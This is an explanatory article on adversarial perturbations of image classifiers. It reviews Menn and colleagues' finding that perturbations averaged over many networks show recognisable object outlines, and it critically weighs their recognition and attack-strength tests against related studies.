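# Human-recognisable structure in averaged adversarial perturbations of image classifiers

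## Adversarial perturbations and why they usually look like noise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint to see, that causes a classifier (a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes) to give the wrong answer. Subtracting the original image from the altered one and brightening the difference usually produces what looks like coloured static, with nothing in it that a person would connect with the right answer or the wrong one. However, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* that when they averaged the perturbations that many networks produced for one photograph, the outline of the photographed object appeared.

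Adversarial perturbations may look like random noise, but they reduce a classifier's accuracy far more. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to photographs that caused AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label them "ostrich" whatever they showed. They also compared adversarial changes with random noise on pictures of handwritten digits. A network still classified 51% of the digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but none when the changes were adversarial and roughly sixteen times weaker.

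### Pixels, scores and gradients

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1, though some papers keep the 0 to 255 range used in image files. Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image is 150,528 numbers.

The network uses this list to compute one score for each class. A final function, softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The class with the highest number is the network's answer. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and the main testing ground for this research, has 1,000 classes in its standard version. Two smaller collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures) and MNIST (handwritten digits), have ten each.

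The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

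The tool for this is the input gradient, which here measures how much the loss changes for a small change in each pixel value. It has one entry per pixel value. A positive entry means that brightening that value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative entry means that darkening it slightly would. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries in one pass.

An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, while a targeted attack seeks a specific one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Their targeted attack aims for the class with the lowest predicted probability, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

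Whether a perturbation counts as small also depends on how its size is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 150,528 values by 0.02 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.02 and an L2 norm of about 7.8, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 makes both norms 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such norm matches human perception exactly. As a rough guide, Kurakin and colleagues limited most of their experiments to an L-infinity norm of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale, because people see such changes only as slight noise, if at all.

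### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the effect can occur in a linear classifier, not just a deep network. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Suppose a picture has only five pixel values, a total above zero means "cat", and any other total means "dog". The attacker may change each value by at most ε = 0.02.

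| Pixel value | Weight | Product | Value after the step | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.78 | 0.390 |
| 0.30 | −0.4 | −0.120 | 0.32 | −0.128 |
| 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.58 | 0.174 |
| 0.50 | −0.2 | −0.100 | 0.52 | −0.104 |
| 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| **Score** | | **0.400** | | **0.370** |

To lower the score as much as possible, an attacker darkens the values with positive weights and brightens those with negative ones, each by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of the weight. With ε = 0.02 and five weights of average size 0.3, the score falls by 0.02 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.03, which is too little to change the answer from "cat".

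In general, the score falls by ε × m × n, where ε is the size of the change to each value, m is the average size of a weight, and n is the number of values. A larger picture has more values, so the score falls further even though no single change is more visible. With 150,528 values and the same mix of weights, the same step of 0.02 lowers the score by about 903.

How much a fall of 903 matters depends on the starting score, which also grows with the picture. If the larger picture merely repeated the five values in the table, its score would be about 12,000 and the step would matter no more than before. But a photograph does not match the weights that closely, so many of its positive and negative products cancel. If their signs were random, the total would typically be around 80, much smaller than the fall of 903. A trained classifier is somewhere between these two cases. Goodfellow and colleagues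 tried the step on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger ε of 0.25, but people can still read the digits easily because the images are nearly black and white.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its effects on the score at different pixels mostly cancel out. In the example with 150,528 values, randomly moving each one up or down by 0.02 would typically shift the total by about 2.6, roughly 1/350 of the shift from the deliberate step. Real networks behave the same way. When Menn and colleagues added random changes of ±0.02 to 200 ImageNet photographs, the average accuracy of four networks went from 81.8% to 82.0%.

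A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that its usual components make it nearly so over short distances. The input gradient can then stand in for the weights. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(input gradient of the loss),

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The plus sign is there because the attacker now wants to raise the loss, where in the table the aim was to lower a score.

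This method partly explains why the perturbation looks like noise. It doesn't require neighbouring pixels to change in similar ways, and it changes a value with a weight of 0.1 by as much as one with a weight of 0.5. Wherever the sign changes from one pixel to the next, so does the perturbation. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, the pattern of signs is the most damaging change possible within the limit, yet Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as "not readily recognizable to a human observer" as having to do with either digit.

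### Five attacks

Menn and colleagues used five attacks. Three use the input gradient (BIM, CW and DeepFool), and two search by trial and error (Square and One-pixel).

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the fast gradient sign step with a very small step size and computes a new gradient each time. After each step, it clips every pixel value to within ε of the original. A targeted attack instead takes steps that reduce the loss for the chosen class.

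The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, with size measured by the L2 norm in the version relevant here. It uses gradient descent to minimise the squared size of the change plus a constant times the amount by which the highest score among the other classes still exceeds the target class's score. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest constant for which the attack succeeds. They designed the attack for chosen targets, but it also has an untargeted form, which succeeds when any other class outscores the true class.

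*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted attack that approximates the network as linear near the image, calculates where the nearest boundary with another class would then lie, and steps to it. Because the network is not linear, the attack repeats this until the predicted class changes. On the five-pixel classifier, it would move each value in proportion to its weight. On two ImageNet networks, it needed changes more than ten times smaller than the fast gradient sign method did.

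The Square attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, *Square Attack*, 2019) uses only the class scores, not the gradient. At each step, it picks a square patch at a random position, pushes the patch's colours up or down to the limit ε, and keeps the change only if it reduces the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares shrink as the search continues.

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) alter a single pixel in each image. They find it by differential evolution, a search that keeps a pool of candidate changes, combines them into new ones and retains whichever do better. Changing one pixel could move 68% of CIFAR-10 test images and 16% of ImageNet test images into at least one wrong class.

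### Transfer, and the puzzle it raises

The source model (some papers say "surrogate") is the network an attacker uses to compute a perturbation, and a test model is a network the attacker or anyone else tries it on. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network under attack, including its weights, and so can use it as the source model. A perturbation transfers when it is made on one network and also fools another.

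Menn and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one network also reduced the accuracy of others, but by much less. They computed BIM perturbations on ResNet-50 and set every change to ±0.02. ResNet-50's accuracy on the 200 photographs dropped from 83% to zero. The accuracy of three other networks fell from between 79% and 83.5% to between 58.5% and 67.5%.

Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between networks with different numbers of layers, and between networks that had no training images in common. The rates varied. Of two similar networks trained to classify digits, the larger produced perturbations that fooled the smaller 20.3% of the time, while the reverse rate was 6.6%. Stronger random noise fooled neither. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) adds that a perturbation made for a neural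 network may even fool a decision tree, a different kind of program.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations transfer between networks because networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights. A perturbation made for one network can then fool another without fitting it exactly, as long as it points in a direction that raises the second network's loss and is large enough. To check this, they made adversarial digits using a deep network and tested a simple linear classifier on them. When both models misclassified a digit, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that their explanation accounts for every case of transfer.

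Whatever the full explanation, transfer makes it hard to dismiss a perturbation as an accident of one network. It must contain something to which several networks respond, and it is fair to ask why people cannot see it. The sign rule cannot be the whole reason. CW and DeepFool do not flatten every push to the same size, and yet in Menn and colleagues' pictures their perturbations from a single ImageNet network look like noise too. (MNIST is an exception: there, even a perturbation from one network can show recognisable shapes.)

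Researchers have disagreed about what this common content is. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations exploit patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people, which would explain why perturbations look like noise. Elsayed and colleagues noted some cases that this account does not easily explain. In one, a picture of a cat, altered so that classifiers would label it a computer even after geometric transformations, took on features that looked like a computer's. But that perturbation had to meet unusually strict demands, so it might be a special case. Menn and colleagues proposed that ordinary perturbations also contain recognisable parts of objects, and that people miss them because each network's perturbation contains only some of the parts, hidden by noise specific to that network.

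## The averaging experiment and how recognisable its results are

To find out whether ordinary perturbations contain recognisable parts of objects, Menn and colleagues computed thousands of perturbations for the same photograph and averaged them. They then asked people, and a classifier not used to make the perturbations, to name the object from the result. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that was largely the same. *Discovering and Analyzing Human-Recognizable Information Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, 2023), a master's thesis in Chinese, gives details that the two preprints leave out.

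The three documents share one test on people and most of the classifier scores, so they are not independent evidence. The 2022 preprint is marked as under review for ICML, a machine-learning conference, but neither preprint appears to have come out in a peer-reviewed venue. No other group seems to have published a replication, so the evidence on recognisability comes from one team.

### The reasoning behind the experiment

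People labelled the training photographs using features they could recognise, such as a car's tyres or a cock's crest. Menn and colleagues argue that a network that reproduces those labels well should therefore rely on at least some of the same features. An attack that fools the network would probably have to alter these features, leaving traces of them in the perturbation. How much the network relies on them remains unclear, because it could also use patterns that people never notice, as Ilyas and colleagues hold.

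Menn and colleagues think that noise and missing parts hide these features, and they give a separate reason for each. Input gradients tend to be noisy, so attacks that follow the gradient pick up the noise. In the thesis, Menn proposes that training leaves this noise in place because multiplying it by an image's pixel values and summing the results gives a total close to zero, so the noise hardly affects the score.

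A perturbation made for a single network is incomplete because the network does not learn every useful feature. The network may not need the whole outline of a car to recognise one, so the perturbation might alter only a wheel and part of the roof.

Averaging could help with both problems. If the noise differs from network to network, much of it cancels. If the missing parts differ too, the average can combine a wheel from one network's perturbation with a roof from another's.

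### How the team made the averages

For the main experiment, Menn and colleagues chose 20 varied ImageNet classes, including great white shark, tree frog, giant panda, ambulance, teapot, broom, pizza and daisy. They took the first ten photographs of each class from ImageNet's validation set, which is kept separate from the training data, for a total of 200 photographs.

The team downloaded 274 trained networks of many designs from PyTorchCV, a public collection. They used 270 as source models and the other four (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and BN-Inception) as test models, which contributed nothing to the averages. Menn reports that the team kept the computation manageable by using only source models that needed fewer than 3.2 billion floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

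Even 270 networks give only 270 perturbations per photograph. To get more, the team made ten copies of the photograph for each network and added different random noise to each copy. They took the idea from SmoothGrad, a method that cleans up pictures of input gradients in a similar way. The full procedure is

V(x) = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢ(x + Nᵢⱼ),

where x is the photograph, m is the number of source models (270), n is the number of noisy copies per model (10), and Nᵢⱼ is the noise added to copy j for model i. Vᵢ is the perturbation that the attack computes on model i. The two sums add up all 2,700 perturbations, and dividing by mn gives their mean. Only the perturbations enter the mean, not the noise that the team added to the copies. For the 200 photographs together, each attack had to produce 540,000 perturbations.

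The noise was Gaussian, so most values were near zero. Its standard deviation, or typical size, was 0.02 for BIM and 0.05 for CW and DeepFool on the 0 to 1 pixel scale. That is about 5 and 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Menn explains that more noise made the averaged pictures clearer but also altered the perturbations more. To choose the settings for the published pictures, the team tried several and looked for the weakest noise that still gave readable pictures with a manageable amount of computation.

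For comparison, the team also computed one perturbation per photograph in the usual way, from ResNet-50 alone and without added noise (the single-model setting).

Menn estimates that running DeepFool for the ImageNet averages would have taken one Tesla V100 graphics processor about three years if the attack had checked the boundary with every other class. The team considered only the ten classes with the highest scores, which made the attack roughly a hundred times faster.

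### Correcting the scores of noisy copies

Adding noise to a photograph changes the network's scores and can disrupt an attack. Suppose a network gives a clean photograph a score of 9 for "tree frog" and 7 for "chameleon", but gives a noisy copy 7 and 8. DeepFool would stop before changing the copy, because the network already misclassifies it. Noise can also change which wrong class has the second-highest score, and some attacks target that class.

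Menn and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how much the noise had changed each score and adding the difference back throughout the attack:

f′(x + N + δ) = f(x + N + δ) + [f(x) − f(x + N)],

where f gives the network's original scores, f′ gives the corrected ones, and δ is the perturbation under construction. In the example, the correction is +2 for "tree frog" and −1 for "chameleon". The attack then starts from 9 and 7, exactly as it would on the clean photograph. As δ grows the correction becomes approximate, and the team justifies it by the near-linear behaviour of networks over short distances.

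### Turning an average into a picture

An averaged perturbation can't be displayed directly as an image because its values are small and some are negative. For untargeted attacks, Menn and colleagues first multiplied every value by −1, which swaps light and dark as in a photographic negative. They then scaled and shifted the values to match the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet images in general. This also corrected colour distortions caused by the averaging.

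Neither inversion nor rescaling can create an outline that was not already there. Inversion leaves every edge in place, and rescaling uses only statistics for ImageNet as a whole, which contain no information about the shape of the particular shark or frog. However, inversion makes the result easier to interpret, and the team chose it because they expected to see negatives.

Clipping is a more serious concern. Attacks normally clip every altered pixel value to between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image. Menn and colleagues left out this step because clipping alone can make a perturbation resemble the photograph.

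If half of the attacks push a pure white pixel, with a value of 1, up by 0.02 and half push it down by 0.02, the average change without clipping is zero. With clipping, the upward pushes become zero because the pixel cannot go above 1, so the average is −0.01. After inversion, the white pixel shows up as a bright spot. A black pixel shows up as a dark spot because clipping removes the downward pushes instead. Even perturbations that had nothing to do with the object would therefore reproduce the white and black areas of the photograph.

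The team illustrated the effect of clipping with a photograph of a lemon. The clipped average had brighter colours than the unclipped one, and its contours were closer to those of the original photograph. Leaving out the clipping removes an obvious way for the experiment to produce shapes by accident, which makes the remaining resemblance more convincing.

### The masking effect

In Menn and colleagues' example of a great white shark, the perturbation from ResNet-50 alone looks like static, while the averaged perturbation shows the shark's outline. The displayed picture is inverted, so the perturbation itself contains a negative of the shark. They call this the masking effect, in which the perturbation resembles features of the object with the opposite sign, and adding it to the photograph lowers the contrast of those features.

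In a linear classifier like the one with five pixel values, a bright fin raises the score for "shark", and a perturbation that darkens the fin makes that increase smaller. The team applies the same reasoning to deep networks, using the input gradient of the class score in place of the weights.

In one of the team's examples, DenseNet-121 classified the original photograph as a tree frog with 87.5% probability. After the team subtracted the frog-shaped pattern from the photograph, the network classified it as an African chameleon with 81.0% probability. The averaged perturbations also fooled the test models across the whole set of pictures.

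The shapes do not always show the whole object. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the average mainly shows the face. In the 2022 preprint, Menn and colleagues also describe halos around the edges of many objects, including the shark and the frog, and say they do not know the cause.

A daisy example in the thesis does not fit the definition of masking. When Menn kept only the stronger values of an averaged CW perturbation, most of them lay in the background and few lay on the petals. The flower is visible because the perturbation largely avoids it, so a recognisable outline does not by itself prove that the attack altered the object's own features. Menn suggests that changing the background to favour other classes can work as well as weakening the object.

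The two attacks that search by trial and error gave mixed results. Averages from the Square attack often resembled the photographed object, but Menn also shows a tree frog with an unclear outline and a shark in which little besides the head and fins stands out. The team did not include these attacks in its recognition tests.

### Could people name the objects?

Menn and colleagues tested people on the 200 averaged BIM perturbations, inverted and rescaled for display. They randomly divided the images into four groups of 50 and gave each group to twelve different participants. Participants chose the best label for each image from the list of 20 classes. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label of the original photograph.

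The team dropped the highest and lowest scores in each group and averaged the rest. The average was 80.7%, or about 40 correct answers out of 50, whereas guessing would give 5%. Most of the averaged BIM pictures therefore almost certainly contain something people can connect with the original object.

Some of the errors may have come from the photographs. Menn examined the wrong answers and found that about 16 of the 200 originals were hard to label even without any perturbation. One is labelled "cab", though a viewer would have little reason to choose that class. If participants had missed all 16 and named everything else correctly, they would have scored 92%.

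However, choosing from a list is easier than naming an object unaided. Many of the 20 classes have very different shapes, and a rough outline is enough to tell a broom from a pizza. Others, such as a cab and an ambulance, are harder to separate, but the preprint gives only the overall average, so readers cannot see which classes people confused. The score measures how often people could match a picture to one of 20 listed classes, and it is unknown how often they would have named the object correctly without the list.

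The larger gap in the test is that participants saw no single-model perturbations, so we cannot tell from the 80.7% how much averaging improved recognition. The published single-model pictures look like noise, and it would be surprising if people did well on them, but the team did not measure this. Participants also did not see the averages from CW or DeepFool. Menn says that cost limited the test to averaged BIM.

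### Could a classifier name them?

Menn and colleagues used VGG-16 to test the perturbations in conditions that they lacked the resources to test on people. They prepared the perturbations as they had for people, then multiplied the values by 0.5. VGG-16 was trained on photographs, which look very different from perturbations, even rescaled ones. Halving the values reduced this mismatch and raised the scores. The team took the highest-scoring of the 20 classes as VGG-16's answer and ignored the other 980.

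They ran similar tests on the two smaller image collections, with 100 images from each. For CIFAR-10, they used 66 source models and averaged the scores of four test models. For MNIST, they trained 101 networks of the same design from different starting weights. They used 100 as source models, and kept one for testing. The table gives the share of perturbations that the test models assigned to the class of the original image.

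| Image collection | Attack | Single model | Averaged with noise | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BIM | 5.5% | 56.0% | 5% |
| ImageNet | CW | 4.5% | 38.0% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 9% | 63% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 10% | 46% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 10% | 21% | 10% |
| MNIST | BIM | 18% | 57% | 10% |
| MNIST | CW | 46% | 44% | 10% |
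| MNIST | DeepFool | 17% | 68% | 10% |

On ImageNet, VGG-16 did no better than guessing on the single-model perturbations but far better on the averaged ones. For BIM, its correct answers rose from 11 to 112 out of 200. It still did worse than people, which Menn and colleagues attribute mostly to the difference between perturbations and photographs. The exact percentages depend on choices such as the factor of 0.5, so the gap between the two settings is more informative.

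The 2022 and 2023 preprints report different settings for the CW attack on ImageNet but identical scores of 4.5% and 38.0%. The settings are c, the constant in the attack's formula, and κ, which sets how clearly the wrong class must win. In the 2022 preprint, Menn and colleagues give c as 1 and κ as 0 for untargeted attacks. The 2023 preprint gives both as 5, and Menn explains that the team raised them to make the recognisable features more visible. One description of the settings is probably wrong. If the higher values are correct, 38.0% is the score for an attack adjusted to make those features more visible.

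On CIFAR-10, averaging helped much less with DeepFool than with the other two attacks. DeepFool was slow, so Menn and colleagues made only 20 noisy copies per network instead of 100, and the average contained 1,320 perturbations instead of 6,600. They also used stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.05. Either difference might explain the low score, but they did not test them separately.

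On MNIST, the single-model scores were already above chance with all three attacks, and averaging did not improve the score for CW (44%, against 46% for a single network). Consistent with these scores, the single-model CW perturbations show clear digits with little noise around them. Some averaged perturbations also contain a different digit, such as a 7 in a perturbation of a 1, an example of the generation effect.

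These single-network digits are good evidence that averaging does not create the shapes, at least on MNIST. However, MNIST images are small and simple, and the BIM attack on them could change each pixel by up to 0.2, ten times the limit on ImageNet. A single ImageNet network's perturbation may therefore not contain an equally complete shape under its noise.

### The cats that only the classifiers recognised

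Classifiers can score an averaged perturbation highly even when people would struggle to recognise it. In the 2022 preprint, Menn and colleagues report that the averaged perturbations for CIFAR-10 cats had outlines that were hard to make out, but that the test models still classified them as cats. Menn gives the rate as 92.5%, compared with an average of 63.0% for the other classes.

Menn and colleagues made 100 images of pure Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance as CIFAR-10 images, and gave them to the four test models. DenseNet-40 classified all 100 as cats, PyramidNet-110 classified 95 as cats and 5 as birds, DIA-ResNet-164 classified 77 as cats and 23 as birds, and ResNet-56 classified all 100 as birds.

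They tentatively suggest that cats and birds vary so much in shape and posture that a network has trouble learning specific features for them. It may instead use one of these classes as a default for images that do not clearly belong to any other. A perturbation with no visible cat could then receive the "correct" label because it does not clearly resemble any class.

This does not account for the CIFAR-10 results as a whole. Cats are one class in ten, so a network that labelled every image "cat" would score only 10%. At the rates Menn gives, cats raise the overall average from about 63% to 66%.

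It may not fully account for the cats either. If the 92.5% is a plain average over the four test models, ResNet-56 must have classified at least 70% of the cat perturbations as cats, even though its default for noise was "bird". Perhaps those perturbations contained cat features that classifiers can detect but people cannot. However, the team scaled down the perturbations, but not the noise, before testing, so the two results are not directly comparable.

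The ImageNet networks also had default classes. When Menn and colleagues gave them 1,000 noise images, BN-Inception classified 99.3% as chain mail and VGG-16 classified 98.9% as doormats. Neither class was among the 20 in the recognition test, where giving the same answer every time could score at most 5%. VGG-16's 56% on the BIM averages must therefore depend on differences between the classes' averages. Because people also named most of those averages correctly, it is reasonable to think they can see at least some of these differences.

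No test on people supports the same conclusion for CIFAR-10. In the 2023 preprint, Menn and colleagues write that the averages from CIFAR-10 and MNIST "consistently exhibit human-identifiable features". They do not mention the unreadable cats, which they had observed earlier and which are hard to reconcile with that claim.

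## Whether the recognisable part is what fools the classifiers

People could match most of the averaged ImageNet perturbations to the right object, but the visible shape need not be what fools the networks. A perturbation could contain a recognisable shark but fool a network mostly through something else in the same pixels. In their 2022 preprint, Menn and colleagues call the recognisable information the "key conspirator" behind the wrong answers. In their 2023 preprint, they write more cautiously that recognisable features play "an important role" and that their experiments do not rule out other factors.

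### Attack strength after averaging

Averaging makes a perturbation smaller, because the networks' changes partly cancel wherever they point in opposite directions. To compare perturbations of equal size, Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each value and multiplied it by ε = 0.02:

V′ = ε · sign(V),

where V is the original perturbation and V′ is the one they tested. Every pixel value then moves up or down by exactly 0.02, whichever attack produced the perturbation and however many networks contributed to it. They added V′ to each of the 200 photographs and recorded how often the test models still gave the right class.

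| Test model | Unaltered | Random ±0.02 | BIM, single | BIM, averaged | CW, single | CW, averaged | DeepFool, single | DeepFool, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN-Inception | 81.5% | 83.0% | 64.0% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 22.0% | 68.0% | 15.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 58.5% | 10.5% | 77.5% | 16.5% | 66.5% | 13.0% |
| VGG-16 | 79.0% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 76.5% | 20.5% | 70.5% | 17.5% |
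| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 7.0% | 18.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Reported mean | 81.8% | 82.0% | 63.3% | 13.2% | 77.0% | 19.7% | 68.3% | 15.2% |

For BIM, mean accuracy falls from 81.8% to 63.3% with a single-model perturbation and to 13.2% with an averaged one. The reported means for the attacks match an average of the first three rows, which leaves out ResNet-50, the source of the single-model perturbations. Including ResNet-50 would change the BIM figures to 47.5% and 13.1%.

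ResNet-50 gets every photograph wrong under its own BIM perturbation but gets 13.0% right under the average. It was not among the 270 source models, so the average probably lacks some of the pattern that works specifically on that network. The other three networks do worse under the average, and their accuracy changes by much more. VGG-16, for example, drops from 67.5% to 12.5%. Averaging therefore improves transfer but loses some of the strength specific to one model.

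Menn and colleagues take the low accuracies as a sign that averaging has left the essence of the perturbations unaltered. The averages can clearly still fool networks, and much of that effect must come from what the source models have in common. But averaging keeps whatever those models share, whether or not people can see it.

The single-model results suggest that a visible shape matters little. ResNet-50's BIM perturbations look like static, and VGG-16 could not identify the objects in them, yet they fooled ResNet-50 every time. Noise may be hiding the shape, as the team would argue, but the attack-strength test does not distinguish a hidden shape from no shape.

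Using a different method, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) also found that using more source models improves transfer. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, they used between 1 and 64 source models to build a single perturbation aimed at a chosen wrong class. Each doubling of the number of source models raised its success rate on networks outside the set by about the same number of percentage points.

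Liu and colleagues also found that simply averaging gradients worked badly with many models, because the gradients conflicted and their average shrank towards zero. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary networks usually lack meaningful content and point in random directions. This conjecture seems to contradict the idea that such gradients share parts of a recognisable object.

The two findings may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues used targeted attacks, which push images towards a chosen class. There are many ways to make a car look like a snake, so Menn and colleagues also expect different networks' changes to cancel out in targeted attacks. An untargeted attack can succeed just by weakening the car's features, so different networks' changes may be more similar.

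### The object against its background

To find out which part of an averaged perturbation fools the classifiers, Menn and colleagues split each one in two. They considered recognisable features too complex to define precisely, so they instead used the whole region inside the labelled object's edge and called this region the contour. They chose it because people identify objects mainly by what is inside the outline. They took the boundaries from ImageNet-S, a dataset of ImageNet photographs labelled pixel by pixel.

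The team kept either the contour or the background part of the perturbation, set the other to zero, and applied the same sign step with ε = 0.02. Across the three attacks, contour-only perturbations lowered mean accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, while background-only perturbations lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

The contour part lowered the networks' accuracy by 45 to 50 percentage points, the background part by 13 to 21, and the whole perturbation by 62 to 69. The contour part had the larger effect even though it covered only 0.83 times as much area as the background part. Every changed value moves by the same amount, so the contour part's L2 norm was also smaller, by roughly 9%. The background part still lowered accuracy far more than random noise did, so the effect does not come from the object region alone.

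Menn and colleagues then varied ε from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01 and again found the contour part more damaging. In their noise-free repeat, the effect of the background part levelled off with accuracy still above 61%, so strengthening the background perturbation did not make up for leaving the object unperturbed.

The upper end of that range is harder to interpret. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) estimated that perturbations made with the sign rule become slightly visible at about 15 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, or 0.06 on the 0 to 1 scale. They warn that large perturbations can cause errors by covering the object. Only a perturbation on the object can cover it, so some of the contour's advantage near ε = 0.1 may come from obstruction. The results at 0.02, about five steps, are more useful here.

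### Does the difference depend on a recognisable shape?

Cutting a perturbation along the object's edge does not cleanly separate recognisable features from noise. The contour part includes any noise that falls on the object, and the background part can include features that help people recognise it. For example, the halos that the team saw around sharks and frogs are just outside the object's edge. Cutting along the edge of the daisy in the thesis would likewise put most of the strong changes in the background part.

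The contour's advantage also has a simpler explanation. In a linear classifier, a sign step confined to one region lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in that region. If a network relies most on the object, its largest weights are there, and a well-chosen perturbation will have most of its effect there too, whether or not the weights form a recognisable pattern.

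Perturbations from single networks, without averaging over networks, behave as this explanation predicts. Luo and colleagues computed perturbations for whole ImageNet photographs on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, using the original method of Szegedy and colleagues and the fast gradient sign method. They then kept only the part inside a box drawn around the object, or only the part outside it. The part inside the box lowered accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation, while accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with the part outside.

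The two experiments differ in that Luo and colleagues used rectangular boxes, which also contain some background, and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. They also focused mainly on the effect on the network that had produced the perturbation, while Menn and colleagues tested transfer. Even so, the object region's advantage appears without the averaging that makes a shape visible. Menn and colleagues could again argue that the single-network perturbations contain hidden shapes. But then the contour test gives the result they expect under either explanation, so it is weak evidence for theirs.

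Attacks on a handful of pixels are clearer evidence, because one pixel cannot show the shape of an object. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, separated 500 CIFAR-10 images into foreground and background and searched each region for the most damaging pixel to change. Changing one foreground pixel made a VGG-16 network misclassify 41.6% of the images, compared with 18.2% for one background pixel. The foreground and background rates were 11.8% and 6.2% for a second network, and 19.2% and 9.8% for a third.

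Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the foreground containing more meaningful information. This fits the widely accepted view that networks use the object to classify the image, but it does not imply that the perturbation itself has to look like part of the object.

Their results also show that changing only the background can fool a classifier. With five pixels, background attacks on VGG-16 succeeded on 48.2% of the images, compared with 79.0% for foreground attacks. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes a small test in which the attack could use the network's gradients but change only pixels outside a box around the object. For all nine photographs, the correct class dropped out of the top ten predictions of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The boxes were imperfect, so a few of the altered pixels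 may have belonged to the objects.

The background perturbations in the contour test were weaker partly because they were taken from a perturbation that the attack had computed for the whole image, and were not designed to work alone. The test measures how the effect of a whole-image perturbation divides between object and background, not how much damage an attacker could do by perturbing only the background.

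The contour test would be more informative if it were repeated with single-model perturbations on networks other than their source. Luo and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, but using the same photographs, boundaries and test models would allow a direct comparison. If the contour part had the same relative advantage before averaging, the clearer shapes that averaging produces could not explain it.

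The other is to scramble the pattern inside the object while leaving its strength unchanged. Shuffling individual pixels would turn the pattern into random noise, which is already known to have little effect, so it would be better to move small patches, keeping some of the local texture while breaking up the larger shape. If the perturbation then lost most of its effect, its arrangement would matter, though perhaps only because the patches no longer matched the parts of the image underneath them. It would therefore also help to ask people to name the objects in the intact contour parts, and to check whether the most recognisable parts also fooled the most networks.

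### Faint pixels at full strength

The sign step creates another difficulty because it removes the differences in magnitude that help the object stand out in an averaged perturbation. A background pixel with an average change of 0.0001 moves by the full 0.02, just like a pixel on the shark's fin.

The participants in the recognition test therefore saw averages with their strong and faint values intact, while the test models in the attack-strength experiment received photographs altered only by the signs of those values. A high recognition score for the full averages does not show that the sign-only versions were equally recognisable.

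Signs can differ considerably from the values they replace. Cosine similarity is one way to measure the difference. It multiplies the matching values of two perturbations, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the two L2 norms. It is 1 if the perturbations differ only in strength, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposites. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.6 between the true gradient and the changes made by an iterated sign attack like BIM. That figure is for ordinary attacks and might be different for averaged perturbations.

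Menn and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 preprint that taking signs can make a perturbation noisy, and they tried to deal with this on CIFAR-10. They removed the faint values before taking signs:

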